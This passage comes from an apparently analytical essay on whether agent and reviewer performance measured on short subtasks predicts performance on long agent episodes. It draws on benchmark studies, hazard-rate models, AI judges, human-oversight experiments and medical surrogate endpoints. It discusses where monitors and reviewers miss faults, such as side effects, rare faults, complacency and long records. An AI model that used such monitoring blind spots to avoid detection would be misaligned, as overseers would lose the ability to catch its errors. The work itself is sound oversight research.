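The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a positive one means the agent did worse on the whole task than predicted from its performance on the stages. The residual can also be negative, for example if the agent corrects its own earlier mistakes.

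Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. The product baseline for completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four in 10% of full runs, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

If the team can also check each stage during the full runs, it can split the residual among the stages. Let *r*ᵢ be the success rate at stage *i* among full runs that succeeded at every earlier stage. The residual is the sum of log(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) over the stages. In Peng and colleagues' example, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the agent falls furthest short of *q*ᵢ on the third.

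If the team tried each repair 50 times and the whole job 50 times, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 nats, meaning that predicted success could be 1.7 to 10 times the real rate. About nine-tenths of the variance would come from the 50 full runs, so more trials of the separate repairs would barely narrow the interval.

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success falls as tasks get longer, and each has a different consequence for reviewers:

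- **Error compounding.** The stages are no harder, but the agent has to get more of them right. Reviewers meet familiar errors, and short pieces are good practice.
- **Harder local work.** Long tasks contain harder stages. Pieces cut from long episodes include them, but standalone short tasks may not.
- **Dependence on history.** Later stages become harder because of what the agent has already done, including its mistakes and the text that has piled up. A cut piece shows this only if it comes with the relevant history.

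### What the residual cannot show

A positive residual shows that the prediction failed but not why. Lost instructions, damaged files and poor planning could all produce the same residual of 1.41 nats. Even the stage-by-stage version shows only where a problem surfaced. To find the cause, a team has to make one change at a time, such as clearing the conversation or repairing the files, and repeat the comparison after each one.

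The result also depends on how the task is divided. Separate starts may give the agent more time in total, and a checkpoint can give it information it would otherwise have had to find. For example, an agent that starts a stage with a bug report doesn't have to find the bug. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a substantial gap between fixing reported bugs and finding and fixing bugs unprompted. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would draw no conclusion.

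Averaging stage success across tasks before multiplying can produce a residual even when each task's own stage rates predict its success exactly. Suppose an agent always passes every stage in half of its four-stage tasks and passes each stage of the others 60% of the time. Its average stage success is 80%, which again suggests 41% for whole tasks. But it completes all of the first group and 13% of the second, or 56% overall. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply the stage rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

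A residual of zero means the number of failures matches the prediction, but the failures could still differ from those in the short stages. An agent might correct many local slips during a long run but fail as often as predicted because of bad early decisions. The reviewer would then have to look for a kind of failure that never appeared in the stages.

Peng and colleagues proposed a procedure but ran no experiment of their own. They compared nine earlier studies with the procedure and found that none had carried out all of it, though several had done parts.

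### Agents that inherit their own work

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects. Nearly all the chains had three bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from code in which people had correctly fixed the earlier bugs, and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier edits.

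The later bugs weren't inherently harder. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61% of first bugs and 76% of third bugs. Its success rate fell from 63% on first bugs to 28% on third bugs when it worked from its own edits. Letting agents keep the conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference on average, probably because the problems were already in the code.

In the simplest set-up, agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs, and in 318 of those cases the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single file, the agent had usually done too little earlier rather than too much. In one chain, the correct earlier fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. Its later fix was right for the file it was meant to change, but a test failed because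 the earlier changes were missing. A reviewer who saw only the later fix could easily blame it instead of the earlier one. Some of these cases may be unfair to the agent, since Jin and colleagues acknowledge that later tests sometimes require things that no earlier report mentioned.

Success on whole chains fell much less. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked from their own edits. Jin and colleagues consider these figures less informative because one missed bug fails the whole chain. But the figures are close to the quantities that Peng and colleagues compare. Taking 20.0% as the expected success rate and 17.0% as the observed rate gives a horizon residual of about 0.16 nats, which neither paper calculates.

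The small residual is compatible with the large drop per bug because the chain fails as soon as an agent gets one bug wrong, and later mistakes can't make that result worse. But a wrong fix can make the remaining bugs much harder, which seems to account for most of the drop. When the early fixes were right, agents did nearly as well on the later bugs as they did when starting from correct code.

The agent's results on separate bugs predicted fairly well whether it would complete a chain, but they poorly predicted what the failed chains would look like, which is mostly what reviewers need to know. The chains were also short, at three bugs each, and Jin and colleagues kept only those in which another model could fix more than half the bugs from correct code.

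Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used larger units of work in *SWE-Milestone*. They reconstructed 98 milestones (groups of changes that together deliver one function) from the histories of seven software projects. Agents scored over 80% when they attempted milestones separately. When they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Peng and colleagues pick out one agent whose score on the scikit-learn project fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

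These scores combine how much new functionality works with how much old functionality the agent has broken. They aren't success rates, so multiplying them wouldn't give a product baseline. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous work. Compounding alone should cause some decline, because many milestones depend on earlier ones.

How the agents failed is more useful for oversight than the size of the drop. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they didn't stop new work from breaking old work. A reviewer who judges one milestone against a clean copy of the project can't see that kind of damage.

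### Mistakes in the history, and longer instructions

In both software studies, the agent's earlier mistakes changed the code as well as the conversation. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of the conversation alone in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). As Peng and colleagues describe the experiment, a model had to keep track of a changing value over many turns. The researchers planted different numbers of errors in its earlier answers while keeping the format and the tested turn the same. The model was less accurate when its history contained more errors. Because the task was artificial, the result shows that errors in the history can reduce accuracy, but not by how much in ordinary agent work.

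A stage can also get harder before the agent has made any mistake. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

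Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Asking for more answers had little effect when the lists stayed the same. Peng and colleagues' method would count the effect of longer lists as a positive residual, but repairing the agent's earlier work would not remove it.

Agents in ChainSWE lost more accuracy along the chain when the software summarised their earlier conversation than when it kept the full text. An agent that starts a stage with a short summary is therefore doing a different task from one that has worked through the earlier stages, and it may make different mistakes.

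### The case for predictability

If agents fail at a steady rate, short tasks predict long ones by simple arithmetic. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a model to explain METR's time-horizon results. In it, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. This is a *constant hazard rate*, and it gives each agent a half-life *h*, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon:

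success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks should succeed on 25% of two-day tasks. The predicted success rate for an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as six ten-minute stages. The model also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was a quarter (15 minutes against a half-life of 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

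Ord's explanation was that long tasks have many stages, all of which have to go right, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Ord presented the fit as suggestive and said nobody knew whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6.

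This change matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict eight-hour results from half-hour ones. The table illustrates what each version implies:

| Success on half-hour tasks | Predicted for eight hours, k = 1 | Predicted for eight hours, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 57% |
| 95% | 44% | 76% |
| 99% | 85% | 95% |

Even if the constant rate were right, the short-task success rate would have to be measured very precisely. A measured rate of 95% on 800 independent half-hour tasks has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so predicted success on an eight-hour task could be anywhere from 34% to 57%.

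The falling curve also doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. METR uses different tasks for different lengths, and some are easier per hour than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the average 60% chance per hour, the agent would succeed on only 36% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with length, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely researchers measure it, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

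### Flat curves, steep curves and changes of rank

Some kinds of work get only slightly harder as tasks get longer. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for completed parts. The average score fell from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest for document processing, from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, and from 0.90 to 0.44 for software.

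Human working time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This probably explains much of the difference between the curves.

Khanal and colleagues emphasise that the models' ranking changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest rate of complete success on short tasks (94.9%) but came fourth on the longest (66.7%). Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but fell to 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest.

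The ranking mostly held despite these reversals. The same four models led at both lengths (GLM-4.5 Air, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3), and the rank correlation between the shortest and longest tasks, calculated from the published success rates, is about 0.8. Every pair that changed places had scored within the margin of error of each other on short tasks. The large differences between models showed up on short tasks, but some differences appeared only on longer ones. A team comparing two oversight protocols could likewise miss a difference if both do well on short tasks, though the comparison of models is only an analogy.

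The other models were Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B. All ten are open models, and even the strongest are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found much steeper declines with still weaker models. In the hardest test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each one before it could see the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. Squaring its eight-link success rate would have predicted 76% for 16 links. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% with four links to 27% with 16.

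Mittal's results partly support the product rule. Across four kinds of artificial task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. And if a model has never failed on short chains, its results on them can't show where its decline will begin.

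The remaining models in that study were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each success rate in the link test appears to rest on only about 15 attempts. Agents that can finish a week's work get through far more than 16 dependent steps, so they don't collapse at the same point. It is unknown whether they decline in the same way at some much greater length. The software studies used stronger models and still found large losses when agents built on their own work, but newer models are stronger still.

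### Which long tasks resemble their stages

The number of stages matters less than how they depend on one another. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred separate renamings in a codebase with a change to a database that forces changes to the storage code, then the interface, then the programs that use it. The database change has fewer stages, but each depends on the one before. For work like the renamings, success on the parts should predict success on the whole fairly well, provided the parts come from the same kind of job. The flat results for document processing are consistent with this prediction, although nobody has tested it with Peng and colleagues' full procedure.

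Checking each stage before the next one starts makes dependent work more predictable too, because each stage then runs under conditions closer to those in which the team measured it. Splitting the work up raises success only if somebody catches and repairs the failed segments. Khanal and colleagues suggest that dividing a very long task into short segments could raise success towards the short-task rate. But at DeepSeek V3's short-task rate of 92.9%, four segments would all succeed only 74% of the time, which is below the 79.8% it managed on the longest tasks.

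When later work builds on earlier work that nobody has checked, success on clean stages will usually overestimate success on the whole task, by an amount that differs between projects and models. Stage results also reveal little about faults in the overall plan. For example, the agent that cut its exploration short in Kirgis and colleagues' study could have carried out every later experiment correctly.

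When a team prepares subtasks for reviewers, starting each one from a corrected checkpoint makes it easier to grade, but it also removes the inherited errors that made up nearly half of the later failures in ChainSWE's simplest set-up. Reviewers would be more likely to see the errors that long work produces if the subtasks came from late in an episode, with the agent's own files and mistakes left in place.

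## Does review accuracy on short material carry over to long episodes?

A well-designed subtask tests a reviewer on one piece of an episode, but the reviewer's job is usually to accept or reject the whole episode. Accuracy on the two would differ even if reviewers never got tired or lost track of what was happening, because a whole episode gives them more chances to be wrong. So a team has to convert one accuracy into the other before comparing them.

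### The accuracy to expect if length did no harm

The reviewer in the earlier example, who wrongly flags 5% of sound pieces and rejects an episode after a single flag, rejects 56% of flawless 16-part episodes. The reviewer is just as careful on the sixteenth part as on the first, so the rate is higher because each episode has 16 chances for a false flag, not because long episodes make the reviewer less accurate.

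Accuracy on faulty work moves the other way. Say the reviewer catches 80% of faulty parts, and each faulty episode contains one. The reviewer approves such an episode only after missing the fault and also raising no false alarm on the other 15 parts, which happens 0.2 × 0.95^15, or about 9%, of the time. With these invented figures, the conversion looks like this:

| | Single parts | Episodes of 16 parts |
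|---|---|---|
| Sound work approved | 95% | 44% |
| Faulty work rejected | 80% | 91% |
| Average of the two | 87.5% | 67% |

Measured accuracy on whole episodes should be compared with 67%. A result of 60% would suggest that length had made the reviewer worse, and 75% would suggest that seeing the whole episode had helped. Peng and colleagues' product baseline provides the same kind of comparison for agents.

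The 91% also overstates how often reviewers find the real fault, because in about one in eight of those rejections the reviewer missed it and objected only to something that was fine.

To wrongly reject no more than 5% of sound episodes, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of sound parts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 935 sound subtasks with no false alarms, but the 400-hour budget covers only 800 subtasks, including flawed ones.

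How many sound episodes a reviewer rejects depends on whether the false alarms are independent. A reviewer who distrusts one style of coding will raise many false alarms in the episodes that use it and few in the rest. If all the false alarms fell in the same few episodes, the reviewer would reject only 5% of sound episodes. So a 5% false alarm rate on subtasks is compatible with a rate anywhere from 5% to 56% on episodes. A study can narrow this range by taking several parts from each episode, but not by taking only one.

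An early mistake may also leave traces in several later parts. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of five traces, the chance of noticing at least one is 83%. Reviewers can also revise their earlier verdicts as they read on, since a choice that looked suspicious in the second hour may make sense by the fifth.

### AI judges on longer records

Most measurements of review accuracy by length come from AI judges, which researchers can run on hundreds of trajectories without recruiting anyone. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label each of the 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or incorrect. They asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the experts' labels and was right about the first error in 65.8% of trajectories.

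Every model did worse on the longest quarter of trajectories. Depending on the model, accuracy on steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

Those drops probably overstate the effect of length itself. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the benchmark's four datasets, so the longest quarter is likely to contain more failures. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely called steps correct too often, which lowers accuracy more on failed runs, whatever their length. A longer trajectory also has more steps that a judge could wrongly pick as the first error.

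However, the trajectories were short, averaging between about 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the dataset and on whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about records with hundreds of steps.

The losses also differed between judges. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed fairly stable on the longest trajectories with extended reasoning but dropped a lot without it. Such a difference would not cancel out in a comparison between two oversight protocols.

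In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used longer records. The judge receives the record of a failed run and must name the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. On the Who&When dataset, their method, DeFA, named the exact step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

Here too, part of the decline occurs because a guess is less likely to be right on a longer run. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one. DeFA did much better than guessing in both. The judge also had the advantage of knowing that each run had failed, whereas an overseer first has to decide whether anything went wrong.

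The scoring rule made a bigger difference than the length. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model for both methods, the simplest method, which showed the judge the entire record at once, named the exact step in 17.9% of cases, compared with 52.7% for DeFA. When an answer within three steps counted as correct, the scores were 68.5% and 71.7%, so the gap shrank from 35 points to 3. A team that only wants to direct a human reviewer to the right passage could reasonably use either method, but the choice matters if the team needs the exact cause.

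DeFA's design is also relevant to how to cut subtasks. It divides a long record into segments and shows the judge one segment in full, with summaries of the others. It also builds two maps of the run, one showing which steps used the results of earlier steps and the other showing how errors spread. When Deng, Zheng and colleagues turned off the segmentation, exact accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. When they kept the segments but removed both maps, it fell to 36.4%.

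This judge worked better on pieces than on the whole record, and knowing how the pieces fitted together helped it even more. That is encouraging for subtasks that come with a good account of the surrounding work. It doesn't show that human reviewers would benefit equally, because they may find the maps and summaries as tiring to read as the record.

Asking more judges may not help much. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had several AI evaluators re-examine a judge's first answer about where a run went wrong, then combined their votes, weighted by confidence. Neither the first answer nor the combined vote located failures well. The method improved only after the researchers used the evaluators' comments to retrain the judge. The evaluators all saw the first answer before giving their own, which may have made their mistakes less independent.

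### Near misses of almost equal length

Long trajectories can differ greatly in how hard they are to judge. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions for desktop work and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the instructions turns each correct recording into a faulty one. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested. A reviewer who saw only the export stage, without the original instruction, would have no reason to object.

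The median item had 121 steps. Lù and colleagues sorted most items into an easy set and a hard set by how often three other models had judged them correctly. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, was the best judge on the hard set. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound items and on faulty items) was 92.6% on the easy set and 80.9% on the hard set. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 87.7% to 52.2%, which is close to guessing.

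The hard and easy items were almost the same length, with medians of 122 and 118 steps, yet accuracy was 12 points lower on the hard ones. Some gap is inevitable when researchers select items for difficulty, but this one is as large as most of the drops in step accuracy that Fan and colleagues found between shorter and longer trajectories. If a team writes short tasks with obvious faults and reviewers then do worse on long episodes with subtle faults, the team may mistake the effect of subtlety for an effect of length.

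In another test, the list of actions was more useful to one judge than the last screenshot. The judge's balanced accuracy was 58% when it saw the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots. It was 49%, no better than guessing, when the judge saw the instruction and only the last screenshot.

The judges were also poor at identifying unwanted side effects, where the person achieves the goal but also does something nobody requested, such as posting an update to a channel the whole company reads. GPT-5.5 rejected the work and named the right type of fault for 78% of critical mistakes but only 24% of side effects, though it may have rejected more of the side effects under the wrong label. Side effects are a particular problem for cut subtasks because someone who cuts a piece around the requested result can easily leave out the unrequested action.

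People made these recordings, so the recordings don't include the loops, crashes and gradual drift that agents produce. Lù and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. The results concern subtle departures from an instruction, which may be harder to detect than an agent's usual failures.

### When the experts are unsure too

An overseer's measured accuracy also depends on how accurate the expert grades are. As calculated earlier, if experts err at random on 10% of tasks, an overseer with a true accuracy of 70% will score 66%. If experts err on 20% of long episodes, an overseer with the same true accuracy will score 62% on them, so the increase in expert errors alone will make the overseer appear to get worse with length.

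The AgentHorizon recordings suggest this worry is realistic. The 850 recordings averaged about 12 minutes each, and annotators made all of them with the aim of correctly carrying out an instruction. Two rounds of review took 2.9 hours per recording, including time spent training the reviewers to apply the same standards. Even so, 462 recordings went to arbitration, and Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of those, more than a third of the 850, because nobody could resolve the doubts about them.

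Reviewing took about 15 times as long as the recorded work. The ratio would surely be lower for an eight-hour episode in which an agent spends most of the time waiting for programs to run. Even so, an expert may not be able to grade a long episode in less time than a person would need to do the work.

Fan and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In pilot studies, their experts agreed less often on the more complicated tasks. For the main study, they gave the experts official solutions to consult, along with labels from three AI models, and pairs of experts then agreed on 89.1% of steps. When a separate group labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the AI models' labels, its labels matched the final ones on 84.1% of steps.

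Some of the disagreement comes from steps whose value becomes clear only later. A web search may look pointless until the agent uses the result ten steps afterwards. AI judges were worst at these neutral steps and often called them correct. A subtask cut from a longer episode therefore needs to include some of what happened afterwards as well as what came before. But later events can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. Fan and colleagues showed their AI judges the whole trajectory but told them to use only the information available up to each step.

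### People checking AI work for a few minutes

Experiments with human reviewers have used even shorter material. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with a coding agent on small programming tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked answers from a web-browsing agent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that used difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

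| Material | People | Minutes per item | Share of AI work that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Python function | 36 | 5.8 if they missed the hidden defect, 10.8 if they fixed it | Two-thirds | Fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects |
| A web agent's answer (last of three studies) | 12 | About 4 | Half | 73% correct with the usual record, 77% with a new display |
| A two-choice question, discussed with an AI | 192 | About 7 | A quarter | 71% correct, below the AI's own 75% |
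| A two-choice question, researched online | 106 | About 20 | A quarter | 73% correct with AI research advice, 74% without |

In the programming study, each participant completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained a defect that the check didn't detect. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

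Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects. They were nearly as confident when they missed one as when they fixed one, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team therefore couldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

Few of the failures came from not checking. Participants did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often it was too general to help, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and still didn't notice the defect.

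The participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after finding the problem, so the figures don't show that another five minutes would have helped the others.

Success ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the one involving refunds. There were only six different defects, each seen about 12 times, so the study gives a reasonable idea of how people handled those six but a weak one of how they would handle hidden defects in general. If the outcome of a long episode depends on one defect, reviewers' success could be near either extreme. Grading many short subtasks helps with this only if they cover many different defects.

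Experience with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The web-agent experiments tested ways of presenting an agent's record. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. One task was to compare the costs of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, made six times, was to estimate a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants noticed.

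In the second experiment, 12 participants tried three types of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type was used on different tasks, so the summaries may explain little of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A longer record contains more reasonable-looking steps, so it could make this error more common.

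In the third experiment, 12 new participants each checked eight answers, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. A new display, built around the list of requirements, reduced the average time from 233 to 221 seconds. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and from 3.6 to 4.8 when participants accepted a wrong answer.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. The difference is two verdicts out of 48, and its margin of error would be about 17 points even if the verdicts were independent. The experiment is too small to rule out a substantial benefit or some harm.

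Recchia and colleagues had much larger samples. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of questions. In the first study, half the participants saw AI-written arguments for both answers before they talked to the AI. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they helped on questions that the AI had got wrong.

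In the second study, freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They could search the web, and half of them also received an AI-written list of points to research, but the list didn't help. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. People who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group.

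The difference in accuracy between the two studies, from 71% to 73 or 74%, can't be attributed to the extra 13 minutes alone, because the second study also had different participants, better pay, access to the web and a different way of using the AI. The extra time was also for checking the same kind of short question, not for reviewing longer work. None of these experiments gave people short and long versions of the same work, so none measures transfer bias in human reviewers.

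Reviewers of short material can use strategies that don't work on long episodes. In the last web-agent experiment, many participants checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves, which is sensible when the task takes a few minutes but impossible when it takes a week. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this narrowed the difference between the two displays. On long episodes, where nobody can redo the work, the display might matter more, or reviewers might do badly with both.

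Prior knowledge is another example. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right on the MMLU exam questions after more than one exchange with the AI. They suggest that some of the gains on those questions may have come from participants answering the ones they already knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. Reviewers are much less likely to know the answer in advance when reviewing a new piece of software.

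Such studies use short material partly because reviewing takes so much time. The 106 freelancers gave 5,088 verdicts at about 20 minutes each, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. If each verdict took eight hours, the same time would yield 212 verdicts, or two per person. The 400-hour example includes only the expert's hours, but in a study with several reviewers per episode, the reviewers' hours could run out first.

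### Rare faults and long runs of good work

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than people would tolerate from an agent they used every day. Frequent errors make an experiment efficient, but they may also make participants unusually alert.

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets in visual searches, such as luggage screening, when targets are rare. Those tasks use pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reading an agent's record, but the mechanism is plausible there too. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 40 pieces of work has good reason to expect nothing wrong in the next one and may stop looking sooner.

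A related problem is complacency, where people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues point to decades of research on complacency in automation. They also interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described checking an AI's work closely at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. According to a review of earlier studies cited by Recchia and colleagues, people are also more likely to defer to a machine when they have a lot to keep in mind. Anyone reviewing a long episode probably has a lot to keep in mind.

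The programming experiment gives weak evidence that alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap in fix rates remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about as many hidden defects before seeing a visible failure as after it.

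If alertness does fade that fast, it affects results in both kinds of study. Reviewers of short tasks with a fault in every second one get regular reminders to be suspicious, while reviewers of a long episode may read hours of competent work before they reach the one bad decision.

Participants in the programming experiment also fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had failed. Some said they had begun to suspect traps. A reviewer at work rarely gets such prompt feedback, so the first-round figure may be closer to everyday performance.

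Planting extra faults is still hard to avoid, because the 400 hours of grading in the example would turn up too few natural ones to measure the catch rate precisely. Suppose 2% of half-hour pieces contain a fault. A team that grades 800 randomly chosen pieces can expect 16 faults. Grading 50 whole episodes of 16 pieces each takes the same amount of work, and the team can again expect 16 faults, spread over about 14 episodes. If reviewers' true catch rate is 70%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for the pieces and 24 for the episodes, so the short tasks have almost no advantage for measuring it.

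The short tasks still give a much better estimate of false alarms, because they include 784 sound pieces, compared with 36 sound episodes. But they measure the catch rate precisely only if the team adds faults or selects faulty pieces. If half of the 800 pieces have faults, the margin of error on the catch rate falls to under 5 points, but reviewers then face 25 times the natural fault rate.

The share of faulty work can also reverse a comparison between reviewers. On AgentHorizon's hard set, GPT-5.5 in Codex approved 72% of sound recordings and rejected 90% of faulty ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that received each recording directly, approved 94% and rejected 62%. With equal numbers of sound and faulty recordings, GPT-5.5 is more accurate, at 81% to Qwen's 78%. If only 5% were faulty and these rates stayed the same, Qwen would be more accurate, at 92% to GPT-5.5's 73%. Approving everything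 would be 95% accurate, higher than either reviewer, but would catch no faults.

A single accuracy figure from a short-task study is a poor guide to accuracy on long episodes unless the share of faulty work is the same in both, because overall accuracy depends on that share. Separate catch and false-alarm rates are easier to carry over, because the team can use them to recalculate overall accuracy for any share of faulty work. But if reviewers become less watchful when faults are rare, the rates themselves will change and the recalculated accuracy will be wrong.

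## What would show that short-task results predict long-episode results

The experiments with human reviewers leave open whether results on short tasks predict results on long episodes. Medical researchers have a similar problem. Finding out whether a treatment helps people live longer can take many years, so they often measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks. This quicker measure, called a *surrogate endpoint*, is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on survival. In an oversight study, the protocols are the treatments, accuracy on short tasks is the surrogate, and accuracy on long episodes is the outcome that matters.

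### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised the death rate

People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are much more likely to die. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the irregular beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe or life-threatening cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether the drugs saved lives.

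*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the trial that finally tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also prevent deaths. It enrolled people whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The treatment worked by the surrogate measure, the suppression of irregular beats, but 63 of the patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size.

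A surrogate can mislead if it accompanies the disease without causing the outcome, or if the treatment affects only one of several causes. Fleming and DeMets worry most about treatments that also do harm in some unrelated way. In 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9% on average, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. AI critiques could cause similar harm if they helped reviewers find local faults but took up the time reviewers needed to check the overall plan.

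Fleming and DeMets would still use surrogates in early trials to decide which treatments to test in a large one. They want the large trial to measure the real outcome, except in the rare cases where researchers have already rigorously validated the surrogate.

### Prentice's criterion

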